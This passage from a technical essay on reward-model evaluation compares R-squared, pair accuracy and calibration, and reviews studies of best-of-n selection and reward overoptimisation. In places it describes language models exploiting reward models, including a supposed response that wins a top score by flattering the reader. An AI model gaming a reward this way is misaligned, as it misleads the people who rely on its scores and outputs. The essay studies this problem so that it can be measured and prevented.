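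A small set of new ratings is enough to correct this kind of offset. If the errors have variance 1, averaging them over 100 independent responses estimates the offset to within about 0.1 point. A remaining offset of 0.1 would lower R-squared by only 0.0025.

The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if all responses to a prompt share the same offset and scale. Suppose a reward model scores French responses one point lower than English responses of equal quality. It would still rank two French responses as well as it would without the penalty, but it would often rank an English response above a better French one.

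Some reward models have offsets that vary with the kind of prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2 at the median length and compared the average scores that 17 released models gave to responses in each half. Every model's average was lower for the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings were only 0.05 lower, which could be chance. If a service began to receive longer prompts, the average model score would probably fall even if people found the responses as helpful as before.

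### Carrying a threshold to new data

A filter with a fixed threshold depends on the offset and scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of six reward models so that it kept about 30 percent of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses to the other half, but on HelpSteer2 five of the six kept 46 to 60 percent.

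The table compares what the thresholds kept on the original half and on HelpSteer2. Each figure is the average of two runs, one with a threshold from each half of HelpSteer.

| Reward model | Share kept on HelpSteer2 | Average rating kept, HelpSteer | Average rating kept, HelpSteer2 | Kept but rated below 2, HelpSteer | Kept but rated below 2, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 47% | 3.28 | 3.33 | 1% | 4% |
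| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 32% | 3.24 | 3.39 | 2% | 4% |
| Tulu-3 | 49% | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2% | 7% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 3.35 | 3.29 | 1% | 4% |
| URM | 59% | 3.28 | 3.36 | 2% | 4% |
| DPA-Mistral | 56% | 3.32 | 3.20 | 1% | 8% |

The larger share kept may reflect more good responses in HelpSteer2 rather than more mistakes by the models. The average rating of the kept responses was higher on HelpSteer2 for four models and at most about 0.1 points lower for the other two. But the share of kept responses rated below 2 was higher on HelpSteer2 for every model. The comparison is imperfect because different people rated the two datasets under different procedures.

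The remedy depends on the purpose of the threshold. A developer who needs exactly 30 percent of the new data can score the new responses and set a new threshold without any ratings. A developer who wants to limit the share of poor responses has to rate some of the new ones.

### When different things make a response good

A linear correction can't help if the features the model learned to reward no longer correlate with quality. Suppose responses vary in correctness, c, and detail, d, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the training data, raters valued both equally, and the model learned to score each response as c + d. The table shows how the model performs when people with different needs rate the same responses.

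| What people now value | R-squared | Squared correlation | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + d, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| c only | 0.00 | 0.50 | 75% |
| c − d | −1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| c − 2d | −0.80 | 0.10 | 40% |

In the last row, people dislike detail more than they like correctness, and the model orders most pairs backwards. Yet R-squared and the squared correlation are both higher than in the row above, where the model is no worse than guessing. R-squared rises because the variance of the ratings grows by a larger factor (from 2 to 5) than the mean squared error (from 4 to 9). The squared correlation rises because squaring removes the correlation's minus sign.

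Total R-squared can hide such a failure if most of the variance lies between prompts. If 90 percent of the variance lies between prompts, the between-prompt R-squared is 0.9, and the c − d row describes the differences within prompts, then total R-squared would be 0.71 even though pair accuracy would be only 50 percent.

Raters' standards may also differ between real datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a separate line predicting ratings from scores for each reward model on each of two datasets, which removes differences in offset and scale. They computed R-squared on prompts left out of the fit.

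| Reward model | Documented training data | R-squared on HelpSteer | R-squared on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | HelpSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| DPA-Mistral | HelpSteer | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| URM | HelpSteer2 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | HelpSteer2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Tulu-3 | Neither | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The three models trained on ratings did clearly better on the dataset that supplied some of their training ratings, and R-squared for two of them fell by at least half on the other dataset. They may have learned what one group of annotators liked, or they may have seen some of the test responses during training, which we can't determine from the public documentation. Results for Skywork and Tulu-3, which were trained on preferences, changed little between the datasets.

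In a comparison of nine scorers on HelpSteer, the models with the highest pair accuracy also had the highest R-squared. ArmoRM had the highest pair accuracy on one half of the prompts (75.8 percent) and DPA-Mistral on the other (75.3 percent).

### Translated prompts and summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that changed prompts and responses separately. It used an OpenAssistant reward model trained on English texts. Each test example was a text with two summaries, and people had marked the better one. The researchers machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

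| Text to summarise | Summaries | Pair accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, and translating the texts lowered it by 2.0. Both summaries in a pair were always in the same language, so a constant penalty for French would have cancelled out, and the loss must come from changes that affected one summary more than the other. Translation errors may have caused some of these changes, since a bad translation can spoil the summary that people preferred in English. If scores and quality were jointly normal, the drop from 72.3 to 65.7 percent when the summaries were translated would correspond to a drop in squared correlation from 0.42 to 0.22, but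 the data contain no ratings to check this.

The last column of the table gives expected calibration error, which compares the model's confidence with its accuracy and is not a form of R-squared. The model's confidence in a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response wins, which is never below 50 percent. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by confidence, took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of pairs. Adding 5 to every score would change R-squared but not this error. A model that gives nearly equal scores to all responses and orders half the pairs correctly is useless for ranking, but its calibration error is close to 0.

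A second experiment, which inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, had a similar result. When a few words in the summaries were changed, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration error rose. When many were changed, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries, although accuracy was worse. LeVine and colleagues caution that the human preferences may no longer apply to such garbled text.

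Even replacing the text to be summarised with completely random words lowered accuracy less than they had expected, so they infer that reward models are fairly insensitive to unusual prompts. That may be true of how the models rank two summaries, but not of the scores in general. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired responses with the wrong prompts, the scores of six newer reward models fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. A wrong prompt can lower the scores of both responses by a similar amount, so the scores change a lot while the ranking changes much less.

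### The same four responses under different prompts

*RMGAP* tests directly whether reward models can identify the best response when a change of prompt makes a different one best. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. *RMGAP* then adds a prompt for each response that makes it the right choice. In one example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal response, while a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a long, casual one. Each prompt comes in three wordings.

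This design removes the two easiest ways to get a high R-squared. If the matching response is labeled 1 and the other three are labeled 0, every prompt has an average label of 0.25, so none of the variance is between prompts. Each response matches one prompt in four, so its average label is also 0.25, and features of the response alone explain none of the variance. A model that ignored the prompt and gave no ties would order exactly half the pairs correctly and pick the right response a quarter of the time.

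Of the 24 models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 had the highest pair accuracy, at 70.0 percent. It picked the right response out of four 49.2 percent of the time, just below the best result of 49.3 percent, which came from a much larger general language model. Both are well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The Skywork model's pair accuracy ranged from 65.9 percent on reasoning tasks to 73.2 percent on safety, so the mix of tasks affects this measure too. One small language model that scored each response separately reached only 43.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, probably because the benchmark counts ties as errors.

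Of these three models, URM had the highest R-squared on HelpSteer2, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 had the highest pair accuracy in *RMGAP*. R-squared was 0.36 for URM, 0.20 for Skywork and 0.15 for Tulu-3, while pair accuracy was 67.3, 70.0 and 62.7 percent, respectively. Three models are too few to say how often the top model differs between the two measures.

The rankings also changed when only the wording of a prompt changed. The Skywork model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58 percent of cases. The large general model, which had to list the responses from best to worst, did so in only 16 percent. However, consistency is of little use without accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

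Small changes in scores can still change a ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that rewording the prompt accounted for only about 3 percent of the variance in the Skywork model's scores on HelpSteer2. But 53 percent of the total variance lies between prompts, which leaves 47 percent within them. If rewording affects each response's score independently and all the effects are normally distributed, about 89 percent of response pairs would keep the same order under two wordings. A complete ranking of four responses involves six pairs, so it would often change.

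The benchmark is a limited test of real preferences because language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the right answer is the response that matches the requested style rather than the one users chose. People checked a random fifth of the tasks.

### Noticing a shift

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone. For each pair they computed an energy score:

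energy = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Low scores give a high energy. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, energy reached 63 percent at separating translated pairs from the originals when only the text to summarise was in another language, 73 percent when only the summaries were, and 77 percent when both were. It was therefore better at detecting the change that did more harm to accuracy, but it is too weak to judge a single pair reliably.

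Adding a constant c to both scores lowers the energy by c, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine that constant. The method therefore works only if the level of the scores happens to be stable on familiar data, and a harmless change of offset would cause a false alarm. The method can also miss the most harmful changes. In the example with correctness and detail, people began to value different things in the same responses, but the scores did not change. Nothing computed from the scores alone could show that the model now ranked the worse response higher.

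New ratings can reveal a drop in R-squared and help identify its cause. If the ratings vary less than before but pair accuracy at each size of rating gap is unchanged, the candidates have become closer in quality. If the average error or the slope of the fitted line has changed but pair accuracy hasn't, a change in offset or scale is the likely cause. Lower accuracy at the same rating gap means the model's ranking has become worse or the ratings have become noisier. With one untied pair from each of 300 new prompts and an accuracy near 70 percent, the 95 percent interval is about five percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

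## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to score highly?

A reward model that fits ratings well on ordinary responses can still choose badly from a large number of them, because the response with the highest score tends to be one that the model overrates. The harm depends on how common very large errors are, which neither R-squared nor pair accuracy measures. Choosing from more responses always helps if errors are normally distributed, but the gain shrinks and can disappear if large errors are common enough.

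### The gain from best-of-n

Suppose that scores and quality are jointly normal among a language model's responses to one prompt, with correlation r, and that quality has a standard deviation of σ. A response whose score is k standard deviations above average then has an expected quality r × σ × k above average. Write mₙ for the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The top score among n responses is on average mₙ standard deviations above the average score, so

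expected gain = r × σ × mₙ

Perfect selection gains σ × mₙ, so recovery equals r for any n, as noted earlier. Landesberg's judge recovered 21 percent, somewhat less than the 27 percent this predicts.

The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Responses sampled | mₙ | Squared correlation 0.25 | Squared correlation 0.50 | Squared correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
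| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.29 | 3.08 |

The gain is proportional to r rather than r², so a model that explains a quarter of the variance within a prompt achieves half the possible gain. With 100 samples, it does as well as a model that explains half the variance does with 16 samples.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a special case in which the score is the true quality plus independent normal noise. They measure overoptimisation by the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores, which here equals the squared correlation. This ratio is the fraction of the increase in score that is a real increase in quality. Recovery is the square root of this fraction, because noise also widens the spread of scores and so raises the top score.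 Wen and colleagues computed the relation to pair accuracy numerically, but their integral has a closed form, the arcsine formula.

### Errors at the top of the range

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with a variance of 1, so that the squared correlation between score and quality is 0.5. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then scores 3.55 above the mean on average, and half of that excess is noise. The mean squared error is 1 over all responses but 3.7 over responses selected this way. An R-squared computed on ordinary responses therefore doesn't measure how well the model scores the responses that a developer keeps.

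Selection still helps in this example because a higher score always means higher expected quality. A rare but large error can make this untrue. Suppose that quality has a standard normal distribution and that the score equals the quality for 999 responses in 1,000. The remaining response gets a score of 10 whatever its quality because it uses some trick, such as flattering the reader. R-squared is 0.90 and pair accuracy is 99.9 percent.

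| Responses sampled | Chance that at least one uses the trick | Expected quality of the selected response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.03 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 0% |

Suppose a reward model scores responses correctly, except for one in 1,000 that is bad but gets a very high score. Sampling more responses and choosing the highest-scoring one helps at first, then hurts as the sample becomes likely to include one of these bad responses. A test set of 1,000 responses would have a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and the reward model would then look perfect.

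### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. To measure how far optimisation had moved a language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. With d for the square root of the divergence, the true reward approximately followed

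best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the score from the smaller reward model can keep rising.

Under the formula for normal errors, the gain from best-of-n would be almost a straight line in d, and β would be close to zero. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, and its square root, d, is 0.80 for 4 samples, 1.90 for 100 and 2.43 for 1,000. The ratio of mₙ to d stays between 1.29 and 1.33 over this range. A clear downward bend means that a higher score no longer brings the same increase in quality at the top of the range.

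Pair accuracy doesn't predict whether the true reward will start to fall as the number of candidates grows. Wen and colleagues plotted the true reward under best-of-n for several reward models, all with accuracies of about 70 to 80 percent. The true reward hardly declined when they used one reward model as the standard of true quality, but it eventually fell for nearly every model when they used another. Frick and colleagues found declines with as few as 32 candidates. On a programming benchmark where tests determine whether an answer is correct, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

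### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the limit of very strong selection in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the score as quality plus error and distinguish heavy-tailed from light-tailed error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values are much rarer.

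Suppose quality and error are independent, and a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold t. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the kept responses falls back to the overall average as t rises. The proof requires a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as t rises.

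We can see why by taking an error whose chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³. A response of quality v reaches the threshold if its error is at least t − v, and the chance of that is proportional to

1/(t − v)³ ≈ (1 + 3v/t) / t³

When the threshold t is large, higher quality barely improves a response's chance of exceeding it, because almost every response that exceeds it does so because of one very large error. If average quality is 0, the expected quality of the kept responses is about 3σ²/t. For σ = 1, this is 0.3 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100.

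Multiplying every error by 0.01 would not change this limit, because the errors would still have a heavy tail. The selection threshold would only have to be higher to approach it. R-squared can therefore be as close to 1 as we like while extreme selection brings no gain.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Suppose the errors have the same distribution as before, and training changes the language model so that one response in every 1,000 has an error above 1,000, while the rest stay the same. Such errors originally had a probability of about one in a billion. The average score rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁹), or 0.01. Quality can barely change, because almost all responses are the same as before. If the errors had an exponential tail, the same change would produce a divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues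 prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

They then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for random token sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

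These results suggest light-tailed errors, but 16,000 samples provide little evidence about events much rarer than one in 16,000, which reinforcement learning can make common. The test also examined the scores, not the errors. The favourable theorem assumes that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. They note that a reward function with an upper limit rules out the catastrophic case. Such a limit still allows the example with the trick, where no score exceeded 10.

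### What an error guarantee has to cover

An average error can still guarantee something about selected responses if selection doesn't make any response too much more common. A response can win best-of-n only if it is among the n samples, so its probability is at most n times its original probability. The mean squared error over selected responses is therefore at most n times the original error. The same holds for the responses that perfect selection would choose. Using this limit once for each kind of selection gives

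loss compared with perfect selection ≤ 2 × √(n × mean squared error)

An error that is the same for every output to a prompt cancels, so we can use the error from within-prompt R-squared. The right-hand side then becomes 2σ√(n × (1 − R²)).

The guarantee is weak. If quality is normally distributed, a response chosen at random from four is on average 1.03σ worse than the best of them, and the bound on the loss is lower than that only if R-squared exceeds 0.93. This threshold rises to 0.98 with 100 responses and 0.997 with 1,000.

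Sriraman and Block use coverage to make the underlying condition more precise. They consider a target language model that gives better responses, and the share of its responses that are at least M times as probable under the target as under the sampling model. If that share is large for a large M, best-of-n needs a great many samples to match the target. More samples also make it more likely that best-of-n selects a response because of a rare error in the reward model. Sriraman and Block credit Huang and colleagues with the earlier analysis based on squared error, which found that best-of-n is not the optimal way to use an imperfect reward model. Huang and colleagues proposed a version that penalises responses that are improbable under the sampling model, but in their experiments ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better or needed fewer samples.

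Sriraman and Block explain this by changing both measures. They judge the reward model by its pairwise win-rate error and the selected response by its win rate, the probability that it beats a fresh response from the sampling model. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. A simple version of the argument shows why n matters. Perfect best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). If the pairwise error is ε, the same reasoning as above limits the loss of win rate to 2nε, so

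win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − 2nε

With a 1 percent error, this lower limit peaks at 74 percent for six responses and falls to 55 percent for twenty. Sriraman and Block also prove that penalising candidates that are unlikely under the sampling model can stop performance from declining as n grows.

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the n in best-of-n sampling, so a response that originally appeared once in a million samples can become the usual one after training. If the reward model overrates that response by 10 points, this adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error on the original distribution.

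Gleave and colleagues (2021) developed a correlation-based measure for this problem in *Quantifying differences in reward functions*. Their EPIC distance first removes differences between reward functions that can't affect which behaviour is optimal. When each prompt gets a single response, this means subtracting the average reward under the prompt. The distance is then

EPIC distance = √((1 − r) / 2)

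where r is the correlation between what remains of the two reward functions. It is a within-prompt correlation in another form, so it ignores prompt offsets and overall scale. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. A small distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong function, but the limit depends on how well the data used to compute the correlation cover the behaviour of the optimised model.

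Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* that a sufficiently low error on the data guarantees low regret. But they also show that, for any fixed level of error, a reward model can reach that level on some realistic data distributions and still lead to high regret. The problem remains when training penalises departures from the starting model. Therefore, no single R-squared threshold is safe for every dataset.

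### Which measures predicted the results?

Worst-case guarantees don't show how well these measures work in practice. Wen and colleagues (2024), Frick and colleagues (2024), and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) each tested reward models and then used them to select responses or train language models. *RewardBench 2*, the 2025 paper, covered more reward models than the earlier two. Two groups trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method, and the third used direct preference optimisation (DPO).

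| Study | Reward models | Final quality measured by | Correlation under best-of-n | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Another reward model | 0.75 | 0.61 with PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | 12,190 human votes | Not compared | 0.77 with DPO |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Benchmarks | 0.87 | Little relation above low scores with PPO |

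The correlations relate measures of ranking to final quality, but they aren't strictly comparable because the three studies used different tests and different kinds of correlation. None reported R-squared.

Wen and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of measure. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the training preferences for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard for the other nine. The table shows how well several measures predicted the quality of the outputs selected and the models trained using these reward models.

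| Measure on the test data | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, five responses per prompt | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses per prompt | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pair accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pair accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

With five responses per prompt, the Pearson correlation predicted the results as well as the ranking measures did. These three rows differ by no more than the uncertainty in each figure, which is about 0.01 to 0.02. We would expect this under the normal model, where each measure determines the others. The experiment's design may also contribute to the agreement. All ten models had the same starting point and differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so they probably had similar kinds of error. The measures might disagree for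 reward models from different developers, which may differ in other ways, such as their offsets or their worst mistakes.

The choice of test data mattered more than the choice among these three measures. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics correlated with the results at 0.61, while accuracy on other subjects correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. Testing on responses from the same language model that later generated the candidates didn't consistently help, which is surprising given the importance of coverage. For a fixed number of scored responses, tests with more responses per prompt generally predicted the results better than tests with more prompts.

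Frick and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments in which people judged the trained models. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring response to each prompt with one at a randomly chosen rank, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models. The reward models' accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted the results.

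The rank correlation between a reward model's ordering of 20 language models and the ordering by human votes predicted almost nothing. As with leaderboards, identifying the best language model doesn't help a reward model choose among responses from a single one.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures over many categories of prompt, and the highest of many correlations is likely to be an overestimate. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly lower than the original Llama model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

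This experiment couldn't have detected an advantage of explained variance, because the training pairs depended only on the order of the scores. The responses used for DPO were also generated before training began, so the language model had little opportunity to find new ways to get high scores.

Malik and colleagues used a benchmark in which the reward model usually has to give the highest score to the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score predicted best-of-16 performance well. When reward models were used for PPO training, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. The benchmark score identified reward models that were too weak, but was not much use for choosing among the rest.

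Some reward models with high benchmark scores still led to much worse results when their base model came from a different lineage than the language model being trained. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix the problem with mismatched base models. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's recipe to your own base model and data instead of downloading the top-scoring model. Poor coverage could explain part of this result, but they didn't test this separately.

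### Correct order, slow learning

Another reason for the weak relation between accuracy and training results is that policy gradient methods use the distances between scores. Suppose a language model gives one response with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. The average update to the parameter that separates them is

average update = p × (1 − p) × (s₁ − s₂)

In the earlier example, with equal probabilities and scores of 1 and 0, the update was 0.25. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same order but an update of only 0.0025, so learning is a hundred times slower at first.

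Razin and colleagues prove that low score variance slows learning in language models in general. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the limit tenfold. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that training on a reward model that orders every pair correctly can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with training on one that orders almost every pair incorrectly. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the connection between variance and speed. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward, because the imperfect scores varied more.

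The variance also depends on the language model. If p is 0.999, the factor p × (1 − p) is about 0.001 instead of 0.25, and the same two scores produce an update 250 times smaller. The best reward model for one language model may therefore train another slowly.

Multiplying all scores by a constant would speed up learning, so comparisons between reward models normally rescale the scores first. Rescaling over all prompts may not be enough, because if 90 percent of the variance lies between prompts, only 10 percent of the rescaled variance can separate responses to the same prompt. Some training methods instead divide by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, which enlarges small differences along with any noise in them.

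Within-prompt R-squared provides some protection here that pair accuracy doesn't. Let k be the standard deviation of the scores within prompts divided by that of the ratings. From the earlier relation between R-squared and the squared correlation,

within-prompt R² ≤ 2k − k²

An R-squared of 0.5 therefore requires k to be at least 0.29, so the scores must have at least 9 percent as much variance within prompts as the ratings. But perfect pair accuracy is possible with any variance above zero. A high R-squared rules out very low variance within prompts only for responses like those in the test set, and only on average over prompts.

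### Measuring both during training

Most evaluations use a fixed set of responses, but a language model's responses change as it learns. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a reward model's accuracy on these changing responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. Their reward model, with about 27 billion parameters, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. They fitted these probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models before training and did not refit them afterwards.

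The comparison model was a judge built on the same language model. It took the probability from its ordinary next-word predictions. Each training run produced 25,600 answers, which the researchers could check for correctness.

| Measure on the answers produced during training | New reward model | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Mean squared error | 0.077 | 0.106 |
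| Area under the ROC curve | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Ranked the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy of the trained model on new problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The variance of a right-or-wrong label is at most 0.25, so the squared errors correspond to an R-squared of at most 0.69 for the new reward model and 0.58 for the judge. The new reward model was better by every measure, but the models trained with the two differed by only 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1. One reason may be that in 57 percent of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so ranking them better couldn't help much. The original model scored 72.2 percent, compared with 72.8 percent after training on random rewards and 76.9 percent after training on the correct answers.

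Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign that the language model learned to exploit the new reward model. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training. But training lasted only 100 steps, which may be too short for the kind of decline Gao and colleagues found.

Their tests on fixed answers also allow a direct comparison of explained variance and ranking. After each method was fitted on 100 labels, the new reward model had a mean squared error of 0.184 on answers to five benchmarks. About 47 percent of the answers were correct, so the labels had a variance of 0.249 and the model's R-squared was 0.26. R-squared was 0.11 for the ordinary judge and 0.13 for a reward model trained on preferences. The area under the ROC curve was 81 percent for the new model and 71 percent for each of the other two. The new model was therefore best on both measures, although the ROC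 areas include comparisons across prompts.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained only on problems that the original language model usually failed. The reward model still ranked most correct answers above incorrect ones, with an area under the curve of 0.89, but it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17 percent were. Training with the reward model gave 74.1 percent accuracy on new problems, compared with 75.3 percent when training used the correct answers. This difference could be due to chance.

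The small gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers is a more plausible cause of the shortfall than overconfidence, to which Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute it. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so overestimating all eight answers by the same amount would have no effect. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and incorrect ones 0.41, partly because this experiment gave credit for correct steps. Rewards based on the known correct answers would have been 1 and 0. The smaller gap would slow learning, as Razin and colleagues describe, and accuracy on the training problems was still rising when the experiment stopped after 50 training steps.

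The study has clear limitations. Both researchers work for the company that built the reward model, each result comes from a single training run, and all the training was on mathematics. The reward model was also about fifteen times larger than the language model it trained. The researchers report finding no earlier work that measured a reward model's calibration on a language model's own responses during reinforcement learning, so there is little to compare their results with.
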